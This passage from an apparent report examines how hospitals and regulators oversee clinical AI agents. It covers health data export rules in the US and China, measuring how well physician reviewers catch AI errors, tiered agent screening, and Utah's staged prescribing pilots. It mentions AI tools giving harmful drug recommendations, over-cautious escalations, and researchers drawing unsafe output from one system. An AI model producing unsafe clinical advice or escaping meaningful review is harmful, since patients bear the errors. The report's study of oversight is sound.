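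The storage rule doesn't clearly prevent an engineer abroad from viewing a record on a server in Dallas. Katten's *New Texas Law on Storage of Health Care Data* reports that an earlier draft would have made Texans' records inaccessible to anyone outside the country, but legislators removed that provision. The removal supports reading the act as allowing remote viewing, although Goodwin's *New Texas Law Regulates Use of EHRs and AI Tools* (2025) describes the question as unsettled and adds that the act may reach organisations outside Texas that handle Texans' data. The company in Boston could therefore be covered directly if it has customers in Texas.

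The National Law Review notes that Florida has a similar law, though Florida's also permits storage in Canada. A supplier with customers in several states can avoid most of the differences between state laws by keeping all American records on servers in the United States. The hospital in Sacramento should also read its contracts with public insurers, since some prohibit work abroad.

### China's routes for exporting health data

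In a third version of the case, the hospital is in Shanghai and the agent still runs in Boston. Chinese law treats health data as sensitive personal information. The three routes for exporting such data are a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a standard contract filed with the authorities, and certification by an approved body. *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (Hao, 2024) is a translation of the CAC rules that set the current thresholds.

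| Exporter and data | Required route, unless an exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure, any personal information | Security assessment |
| Any exporter, "important data", which the authorities have designated as such | Security assessment |
| Other exporter, health data on 10,000 or more people since 1 January | Security assessment |
| Other exporter, health data on fewer than 10,000 people since 1 January | Standard contract or certification |

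The English summary from the State Council of China gives the health data threshold as "over 10,000", so a hospital that reaches exactly 10,000 should ask the regulator. An assessment is valid for three years. Hunton's *Personal Information Protection Certification* describes the certification rules that took effect in January 2026, under which a certificate is also valid for three years.

The number of patients may not matter for a large hospital. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities commonly treat internet hospitals and large medical record platforms as critical infrastructure or as handlers of important data. If the hospital in Shanghai is a critical infrastructure operator, it may need a security assessment before its agent sends even one patient's notes to Boston.

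Exporters need none of the three routes if they send non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year. Two other exemptions are relevant to patients. One covers exports necessary for a contract with the person concerned, and the other covers exports necessary in an emergency to protect someone's life or health, which would not include routine chemotherapy planning.

Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out* describes the CAC's hotel-booking example, which shows the limits of the contract exemption. A company may use the exemption to send a guest's data abroad to book a foreign hotel, but not to book a hotel in China merely because the servers are abroad. By analogy, the exemption would probably cover the data of a patient in Shanghai who arranges treatment in Boston. It would not cover the data of a patient treated in Shanghai if the data leave China only because the agent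 runs elsewhere.

Even when the hospital needs no export route, it must still tell patients about the export, obtain their separate consent and assess the privacy risks. Rules for organisations with data on fewer than 100,000 people took effect in September 2026, and China Briefing's *China simplified data compliance for small companies* presents them as making exports easier. Squire Patton Boggs' *China introduces simplified personal information protection regime for small-scale personal information handlers* (2026) finds no new relaxation of the export requirements. Nearly all the listed exemptions already existed, which supports this reading over China Briefing's, so a small clinic should not expect to export health data freely.

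Genetic data fall under further rules. Thibaut (2026), in *Balancing openness and control*, describes a system in which several agencies oversee health data and some restrictions on overseas storage date from 2014. Draft rules of May 2026 would ease lower-risk medical collaboration through ethics review while keeping tight control of sensitive genomic data. For tumour sequencing, the hospital in Shanghai would have to check the genetic resource rules as well as the CAC's before sending anything to the laboratory in Boston.

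Regulators have begun to enforce the export rules. Mondaq's *China Cross-border Data Transfer* describes a penalty against Dior's Shanghai company, which had sent customer data to Paris without a valid route, separate consent or encryption. A data breach prompted that investigation, and a leak from the agent's logs could similarly lead the authorities to examine every transfer the hospital has made.

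### Designs that keep more data in place

A hospital can avoid some of these rules by sending less data. The four main designs for doing this differ in what outsiders can still learn and how much evidence the approver receives.

| Design | What it may still reveal | Cost to the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent inside the hospital | Logs, support sessions and queries to outside services | Evidence stays in the record, but the supplier may be unable to investigate errors |
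| Send only selected fields | The fields themselves, which may identify a patient with a rare disease | A missing field can hide the reason a plan is wrong |
| Train a shared model without pooling records | Model updates, from which an attacker may recover some training data | She cannot inspect other hospitals' cases to see why the model fails |
| Compute on encrypted data | Usually the size and timing of requests | She may receive a result with little explanation |

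Running the agent inside the hospital is the most useful option for treatment planning because the oncologist can open the laboratory result or scan behind each recommendation without anyone exporting it. But the hospital has to pay for hardware and specialist staff, and control the agent's queries to outside services. The best commercial models may also not be available to install on the hospital's own servers.

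Models that hospitals can install themselves have performed well in at least one diagnostic test. In *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025) gave 70 difficult published cases to Llama 3.1, a downloadable model. Llama's suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4, which ran on its developer's servers. Both models are now old, and the test involved diagnosing from written cases rather than planning treatment from a live record.

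Sending selected fields is cheaper, but someone must decide in advance what the agent needs. One of HIPAA's de-identification methods removes all dates linked to the patient except the year. Applying it to the request to Utrecht would remove the dates that show whether the scan predates the chemotherapy. The hospital could instead state how many days before or after the last chemotherapy cycle the scan was taken. The oncologist should also see a list of what the hospital withheld, so that she does not mistake a missing field for a normal result.

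In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the changes to the model. The coordinator combines them and returns an improved model, and the process repeats. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used this method at 71 sites on six continents, with scans from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Compared with a model trained on public data, their model was 33% better at outlining the tumour that surgeons would target and 23% better at outlining the whole extent of the tumour.

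The public dataset was much smaller, so the result mainly shows the benefit of learning from more patients. It does not show that federated training works as well as pooling the records, and it does not measure patient outcomes. Thibaut recommends that foreign companies in China use federated learning and run trained models locally. Companies need both, because even with federated training, a new patient's notes still leave Shanghai if the finished agent runs in Boston.

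Some forms of encryption let a server calculate on data without decrypting them, so that only the hospital can read the answer. This would protect a patient's results from staff in Boston and from anyone who broke into the server. But it is much slower than ordinary computation, and it is especially hard to use with an agent that chooses each query based on the last answer, because the server cannot read a kidney result and so cannot readily use it to determine whether to look for an earlier one. The method is better suited to a fixed calculation, such as a risk score.

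Encryption does not remove the legal duties either. Bricker Graydon's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* explains that a cloud company remains a business associate even if it holds only encrypted data and has no key. Encrypted records also count toward the Justice Department's thresholds. The oncologist can accept a protected calculation only if the hospital can show her the inputs alongside the result.

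## Designing a review that catches errors

An oncologist with the right licence, a precisely worded order and all the relevant data on her screen can still approve treatment that harms the patient. Her review protects patients only to the extent that she notices the agent's errors and leaves its correct plans intact, and a hospital can measure how often she does each.

### Four conditions a hospital can check

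In a 2026 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician does not by itself make oversight meaningful. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they say the reviewer must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. They want hospitals to build these conditions into the work instead of relying on individual vigilance.

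A hospital cannot audit "knowledge" or "time" until it decides what to look for. The table suggests a check for each condition in Lyon.

| Condition | What should be true | How the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The oncologist knows the agent's typical errors and can see which results and scans it used | Give her past cases with known faults and ask her to find them |
| Time | Her schedule allows as many minutes per plan as a careful review takes | Time some careful reviews, then compare them with the logged times on a busy day |
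| Authority | She can reject a plan without asking a manager or suffering a penalty | Follow up a sample of rejections and ask whether anyone pressed her to reverse them |
| Practical ability | A rejection stops the order, and staff can treat the patient without the agent | Reject a test order and confirm that nothing reaches the pharmacy; run one clinic with the agent switched off |

The second half of the last check comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, which lists similar conditions and adds that the clinician must be able to proceed safely when the system is unavailable. An oncologist who can't get the day's orders written without the agent is under pressure to accept the agent's orders.

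It is harder for a reviewer to know enough about an agent than about a tool that makes one recommendation. According to *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, the reviewer may need to know the agent's current state, what it has already done, what it will do next, and when it stops or hands over to a person. Vendors don't always show this. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an older model because newer ones didn't show users which tools they called. The hospital's contract with the vendor should therefore require a readable log of the agent's searches.

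Training helps only up to a point. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that clinicians will learn more about AI as medical schools teach it, but automation bias will continue to affect them under pressure. He also warns that rushed health systems, especially poorly funded ones, leave clinicians little opportunity for oversight.

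Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions will miss some kinds of error. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet viewpoint, calls human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic than protective, partly because it relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer, who can miss harms to particular groups of patients. If the agent in Lyon tended to suggest weaker treatment for older women, the oncologist would see its orders one at a time, and each might look defensible. Someone else has to compare the agent's plans across groups of patients.

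### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

Researchers test for automation bias by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know is wrong. The 2023 experiment behind the California bill's accuracy figures was one such test. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that the experiment randomised 457 clinicians, and that showing them which parts of the image had influenced the biased AI did not significantly protect them from its errors.

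In a small randomised trial in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour AI training course that included evaluating AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group with unaltered advice. The errors thus lowered accuracy even among trained physicians, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

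In both experiments, the clinicians worked on written cases with no patient at risk. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined real consultations in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Staff in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya could ask GPT-4o for advice from within the record system. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these encounters from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, most often an inappropriate drug. The clinicians followed 25 of the harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

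The clinicians therefore avoided 42% of the harmful recommendations entirely, but this figure probably overstates how many they recognised as harmful. In 62% of all encounters, they changed nothing in response to the AI, so some of them may have avoided bad advice only because they ignored the AI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later cluster-randomised trial in Kenya that found the opposite problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had warned that something in the record looked wrong or harmful. They rated 91.8% of the advice as safe or mostly safe, yet clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

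If a hospital only warns its staff not to trust the agent, they may therefore accept fewer of its mistakes but reject more of its good advice. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for health facilities, also warns of confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI when it agrees with their first impression and dismiss it when it doesn't. Clinicians who do this become more confident without learning much from the agent.

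### Reviewing plans after the conversation

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a form of review similar to the one in Lyon, in which a physician receives a finished proposal. They used g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical conversation system AMIE with guardrails. One agent interviews the patient. A second checks each of the first agent's replies and removes any individual medical advice. A third writes a note with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reviews the note and either sends the message, edited if necessary, or asks for a follow-up consultation.

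Actors played patients in 60 invented cases over text chat. They went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold medical advice. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

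Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The raters also preferred the combined results of g-AMIE and its reviewer to those of the other two groups. But the reviewers accepted 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, with or without edits, while automated scoring found the leading diagnosis correct in only 81.7% of cases. By that scoring, at least seven of the 56 accepted messages came from cases with a wrong leading diagnosis.

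The plans were weaker than the diagnoses. On average, they contained 38.5% of the next steps in the reference answer, slightly more than the human groups' plans. A plan can omit some of those steps and still be safe, but the reviewers' high acceptance rate does not mean that the plans were complete. The independent physicians judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases.

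Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, note that the set-up did not match existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. They did not plant errors in the notes, so the study provides no detection rate. The study supports the claim that delayed review can save time, and it gives hospitals a reason to measure omissions separately from mistakes in what the plan contains.

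### Letting agents screen cases first

To save more time, a hospital could have other agents check each case and pass only the doubtful ones to a clinician. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built such a system with up to three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Software first selects the kinds of expertise a case needs and assigns an agent for each to a tier. Every agent gives a risk level, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should move up a tier. If one agent requests escalation, or the tier agrees on it, the case moves up unless the next tier refuses it. A final agent combines all the opinions. The system can also request human review.

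A tiered system of AI reviewers beat the best competing methods on four of five safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2%. Removing the first tier lowered performance the most, and using a stronger model there raised it, presumably because an error that the first tier misses may never reach the others. A hospital should therefore not use its cheapest model for the first check.

The results do not justify leaving the screening to agents. On the medical triage benchmark, the system scored 62% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57% for the next best methods. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that feedback from clinicians raised its triage accuracy from 40% to 60%. But their benchmarks do not show how many dangerous treatment plans the system would fail to send to a clinician.

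The agents often requested human review when they were highly confident, mainly because they rated the risk as high or critical. A rule that escalated only uncertain cases would have missed these. In Lyon, a plan should therefore go to a person whenever a possible error would be severe, however confident the agent is. Kim and colleagues let a higher tier refuse a case, but the hospital should not let one agent cancel another's request for human review.

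### Why trust does not measure error detection

In Yan and colleagues' study, three physicians from different health systems assessed answers by OpenAI's o3 to 315 cases with images, taken mainly from examinations and textbooks. They compared the model's reasoning when it could search guidelines and use calculators with its reasoning when it had no tools. On treatment questions, they preferred the version with tools in 89.57% of cases, and the reason they gave most often was that it cited literature and guidelines.

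The preferred model answered only 34.9% of the cases correctly, as graded by another AI model against the reference answers. When the physicians ranked its final answers against those of two other models, they put 23.9% of its wrong answers first. The result is worse from the patient's side, since almost a third of the answers the physicians ranked first (49 of 154) were wrong.

The study can't show how many errors the physicians would have stopped, because they had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong and they would have approved none of them. To measure this, researchers would have to give physicians a mix of correct and faulty plans, let them reject any number, and count the faulty plans approved and the correct plans rejected.

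In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues published a study of prostate cancer radiotherapy at a Toronto hospital, in which physicians compared plans made by machine learning with plans made by people, without knowing which was which. They found 89% of the machine's plans acceptable and chose them over the human plans in 72% of comparisons overall. The median time for the whole planning process fell from 118 hours to 47. But when the chosen plan would be used to treat a patient, the physicians chose the machine's in 61% of cases, compared with 83% in an earlier simulation.

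Reviewers may judge differently when a patient's care is at stake, so a hospital should test its review in the real workflow as well as in a training room. The study was not designed to measure whether physicians notice a dangerous plan. The more recent experiment in which language models adjusted the dose settings did not measure this either, because it assessed the plans and not the reviewers.

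### Calculating missed errors and reviewer time

A hospital can estimate how many errors will get past its reviewers with a short formula:

Errors that reach patients = number of plans × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose the agent in Lyon drafts 1,000 plans a year, 4% of them contain a serious error, and the oncologists detect 60% of those errors. The oncologists catch 24 of the 40 faulty plans, and the other 16 reach patients. If each review takes six minutes, the oncologists review plans for 100 hours a year, or slightly more than four hours for each error they catch.

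The table compares this with other arrangements. All the figures are invented, including the detection rates.

| Review of 1,000 plans with 40 errors | Reviewer hours | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| One reviewer, 15 seconds per plan, 10% detected | 4 | 36 |
| One reviewer, six minutes per plan, 60% detected | 100 | 16 |
| Two reviewers working independently, each detecting 60% | 200 | About 6 |
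| Two reviewers, but the second sees the first signature and finds only 30% of what the first missed | 200 | About 11 |
| One reviewer for all plans and a second for the 200 riskiest, which contain 24 of the errors | 120 | About 10 |

If the oncologist in Sacramento signed forty orders in ten minutes, she would have fifteen seconds for each. The approach in the last row is a better use of review time than reviewing everything twice, if the hospital can tell in advance which plans are risky. The hospital should also do the calculation separately for errors that could kill and errors that would cause only inconvenience, since a total of 16 could consist of either.

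Hospitals can easily record how often reviewers accept, edit or override the agent's output, and *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists all of these as evidence about a review. But none of these rates measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose oncologists reject six plans in 1,000, and all six are faulty. They have caught six of the ten faulty plans if 1% of all plans are faulty, but only six of 40 if 4% are.

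### Choosing how the review works

If the oncologist reads the agent's order first, she may look for reasons to agree with it. The hospital could show her the facts before the recommendation: the dates of the scan and the last chemotherapy cycle, the latest kidney function and blood counts, and any missing results. For high-risk drugs, she could record her own choice before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, but it reveals any disagreement before she can talk herself out of it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which withholding some of a model's recommendations reduced automation bias.

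A radiation oncologist can't calculate a radiation dose plan in her head, so she should begin her review with the plan's inputs. If the screen opens with "scan taken before chemotherapy", she doesn't have to infer this from a plan that looks good. The agent's written explanation should come last, because citations made the physicians in Yan and colleagues' study more willing to trust the model, and a correctly quoted guideline can still be the wrong one for the patient.

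A second reviewer helps most if they work without seeing the first decision and are likely to notice different things. For a dose plan, a physicist can check the calculation while the radiation oncologist checks whether the treatment suits the patient. Two oncologists reading the same summary may both miss a result that the agent left out. Requiring a second signature can also weaken the first review if each doctor assumes that the other has checked carefully.

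**Seeded test errors.** The hospital can measure how often reviewers catch errors by occasionally adding faulty plans for fictional patients to the queue. The faults should resemble real ones, such as an outdated scan, a missing kidney result or a dose from the wrong cycle. The test should also include correct plans for fictional patients, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Software must prevent the test orders from reaching the pharmacy. Staff should know that the tests take place but not when, and the hospital should use the results to improve the review, not to punish individuals.

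A small test gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. In the example above, that range corresponds to between 11 and 22 errors reaching patients. If reviewers catch six of ten seeded errors, the interval is 31% to 83%, so the hospital learns little. Departments with few cases could pool their tests with other hospitals that use the same agent.

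**Batch limits.** The legal standard for signing many orders at once is unclear in California, but the time a careful review takes sets a practical limit. An oncologist with an hour for reviews that take six minutes each should receive no more than ten plans. Any further plans should wait or go to a colleague. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat, and that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to computer prompts later in a series. The hospital should compare the share of errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a session, and shorten the session if that share drops.

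Reviewers need to be able to escalate a case as well as approve or reject it, because an oncologist who is unsure may otherwise approve to keep the clinic moving. Escalation can be automatic when a drug is new to the patient, a result falls outside the limits the oncologist set, or her choice differs from the agent's. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information and with what power to reverse it. For escalated cases, the hospital should also name a deputy and set a deadline. If nobody answers by then, the order stays on hold unless waiting is more dangerous than treating, in which case the oncologist on duty decides.

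Escalation needs reviewers with spare time. If the rules send 200 plans a year to a second oncologist and each takes six minutes, she needs 20 hours a year to review them. A hospital that adopts the rules without setting aside this time only shifts the backlog to her.

### When review makes a good plan worse

Some doctors question whether human review improves a capable system's results. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI. It concedes that such tasks do not reflect the breadth and depth of clinical practice.

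Similarly, in the g-AMIE study, the reviewing physicians' edits did not improve the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of cases, and made it worse in 21.7%. When the same physicians edited notes by human interviewers, diagnostic quality tended to improve. One explanation is that g-AMIE's notes had less to correct. Another is that physicians often shortened them, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, so some of the 21.7% may reflect lost detail rather than changes that would have hurt a patient.

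The formula above leaves this effect out, because it assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct plan. In the example, 960 of the 1,000 plans are correct and the oncologists catch 24 errors. If they also turned 24 of the correct plans into faulty ones, the review would achieve nothing, assuming equally serious errors on both sides. They would only have to spoil 2.5% of the correct plans to do this. In general, review does more good than harm if the share of correct plans that reviewers spoil is smaller than:

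(error rate × detection rate) ÷ (1 − error rate)

If a better agent makes errors in only 1% of plans and reviewers still detect 60% of them, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Careless edits therefore matter more as the agent improves. Reviewers may also detect a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which would lower the limit further.

This supports changing the review more than abolishing it. The errors are rarely equally serious in practice. Stopping a fatal dose is worth many unnecessary delays, although a wrong edit could be fatal too. The oncologist may also know something that no benchmark includes, such as the patient's preference to stop treatment rather than lose the feeling in her hands. Automated checks can screen every plan for interactions and outdated scans, which leaves the oncologist more time for questions that depend on the patient.

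The hospital can also make harmful edits less likely. The software should keep notes separate from orders, so that shortening a note doesn't change the order. If the oncologist changes a drug or dose, she should give a reason, and the new order should go through the same interaction and dose checks as the agent's. For a major change, a pharmacist or second oncologist should review both versions.

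To find out whether its own reviewers help, the hospital can keep the agent's original plan alongside the approved one. Every few months, specialists can rate a sample of the pairs that differ, without knowing which plan is which. Raters in the g-AMIE study similarly compared unedited notes with edited ones. If the specialists find that doctors mostly improve the drug choice but worsen the follow-up schedule, the hospital can ask the oncologist to concentrate on the drug and the nurse who runs the clinic to check the schedule.

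## Reducing prior approval in stages

A hospital that has measured its reviews may find that they add little for some routine actions, and may want to let the agent carry these out without prior approval. It can make this change in stages, with physicians first checking every action before it takes effect, then every action afterwards, and finally only a sample. Utah is testing this approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose system writes first prescriptions for acne.

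Both companies work in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a government waives or adapts specified rules for a limited time. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign each agreement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. The agreement waives only state rules, so it does not settle whether federal law lets software prescribe.

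### Renewing prescriptions with Doctronic

A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity, photographs the label on the medicine and answers a chatbot's questions about symptoms, side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

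The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the permitted drugs. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The list had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners, and contained no controlled substances. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

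The agreement sets out three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in another Utah pilot, must meet minimum agreement rates. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that physicians must agree with its AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000.

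Utah has since made Doctronic's first stage longer. Each group of medications now advances separately, once the company has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Under the original rule, physicians might have seen only a few blood thinner renewals among the first 250 cases. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so if these are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

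Doctronic was still in the first stage in October 2026, when the Hungarian news site Origo reported that a physician had to approve every renewal. The agreement's first term ended that month, and continuing it requires a decision by the office.

### First prescriptions with Nolla

Nolla's pilot began on 5 October 2026 and is open to adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in a medical questionnaire, then the system scores the acne and chooses a treatment. HealthDay (2026) reports that the system can prescribe only eight creams and gels. Fixed rules called "hard stops" block a case or send it to a physician if, for example, the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

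| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted prescriptions | Renewals of about 190 drugs | First prescriptions of eight acne creams and gels |
| Review before issue | Originally the first 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 100 patients, by two physicians licensed in Utah |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Review of a sample | 5% to 10% each month | At least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |
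| Conditions for leaving the first stage | The office's approval; no minimum agreement rate in the agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop |
| Latest reported stage | First | First |

Press accounts of these stages differ. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports about 500 patients in Nolla's second stage, while HealthDay reports 400. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that sampling starts after 500 cases in total, the first 100 plus the next 400, which probably explains the difference. 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state and HealthDay instead describe weekly reviews and monthly samples, and the state's account is safer to rely on because the state supervises the pilot. Some reports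 mention one reviewing physician, but the state and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* specify two for the first stage.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them. In February, Zinsmaster (2026) wrote in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that physicians would check 250 renewals in each drug class, which differs from the agreement but matches the state's current rule.

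In the state's own account of Nolla, the office requires 95% agreement "across hundreds of cases" before a pilot can leave the first stage, but that stage has only 100 patients. Unless many of them need several prescriptions, the office will have to extend the stage or accept fewer cases.

### Doctronic's first five months

Utah published data on the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and the physicians would disagree with about 65 of them. Physicians can hold these back in the first stage, but in the second the prescriptions would reach the pharmacy before a physician objected.

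These 65 cases are not necessarily errors. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewers wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. Neither approved the rest, which amount to about 22 of every 1,000 requests.

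The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour, because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second reviewers had also checked the 655 accepted renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, claims that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and this claim may have the same problem. A fair test would require two physicians to review the same random set of requests without seeing each other's answers.

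The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. The physicians considered this appropriate in 69% of these cases and overly cautious in 31%, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests overall. The office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But a tuned system might also approve some of the cases that were correctly passed to a physician, and the published agreement rates would no longer apply to it. The company should therefore have to repeat the first stage after such a change.

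Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. However, outside researchers have obtained unsafe output from Doctronic's system.

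### How much a few hundred cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because a rare error can easily be absent from 250 cases. If the rate were 1.2%, the chance of seeing no errors would be:

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 5%

A first stage without serious errors therefore rules out serious error rates above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 1.2%, the next 1,000 renewals would contain about 12 serious errors. Dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate limit. For Nolla's first 100 patients it is about 3%, which may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin but not for a blood thinner. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, physicians would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. These limits assume that reviewers notice every error, so the true limits are higher.

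Nolla's 95% agreement threshold has a similar weakness. If physicians agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 89% to 98%, so the next 400 cases could produce between about 8 and 44 disagreements. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing the test, while one with a true rate of 95% would fail it 38% of the time. The state could reduce both kinds of mistake by requiring more cases, or by requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a minimum.

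Sampling in the third stage catches even less. If physicians review a random 10% of prescriptions, each faulty one has a 90% chance of escaping the sample. With *n* faulty prescriptions, the chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − 0.9^*n*

This reaches 90% only when *n* is about 22. At the lower end of Doctronic's range, a 5% sample, it takes about 45. If a system made two serious errors a month, a 10% sample would need about 11 months to have a 90% chance of including one, and the physician would still have to recognise it. A hospital can improve these odds by choosing more of its sample from risky cases, such as patients with kidney disease or several interacting drugs. It should still choose part of the sample at random, since it may be wrong about which cases are risky.

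### Why agreement is not a good outcome

Doctronic's reviewing physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If a patient does not mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both miss it. They would then agree on the renewal and the agreement rate would rise, but the patient would keep taking a drug that had become dangerous.

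The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes patient information that Doctronic may be missing. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, while a full health record can also contain blood pressure trends, laboratory results, allergic reactions and a discharge summary showing that a hospital stopped the drug. The office argues that such records matter less here because the permitted list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. But it also names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes laboratory checks for several other permitted drugs.

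A physician's decision is also an imperfect standard. According to the memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues often approve renewals in a queue without looking closely at recent results. An AI that matched their decisions would repeat their oversights. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first could also agree with it more often because of automation bias. When the AI and the physician disagree, the AI may be right. In the company's study of 500 telehealth consultations, which AP reports had no independent review, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81%. Experts preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36% of the cases where the two differed. The study is weak evidence about renewals because it concerned diagnosis.

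To find out whether patients benefit, the state would have to follow them after the renewal and compare them with similar patients who renewed in the usual way. For blood pressure drugs, it could check patients' blood pressure and whether they kept taking the drug, fainted or went to hospital. The office says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. Under this schedule, Utah could reduce physician review before it knows how patients fare. Some outcomes take years to appear, but dizziness, bleeding and emergency visits can show up within months, so the state could require data on these before the second stage.

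### The licensing board's objections

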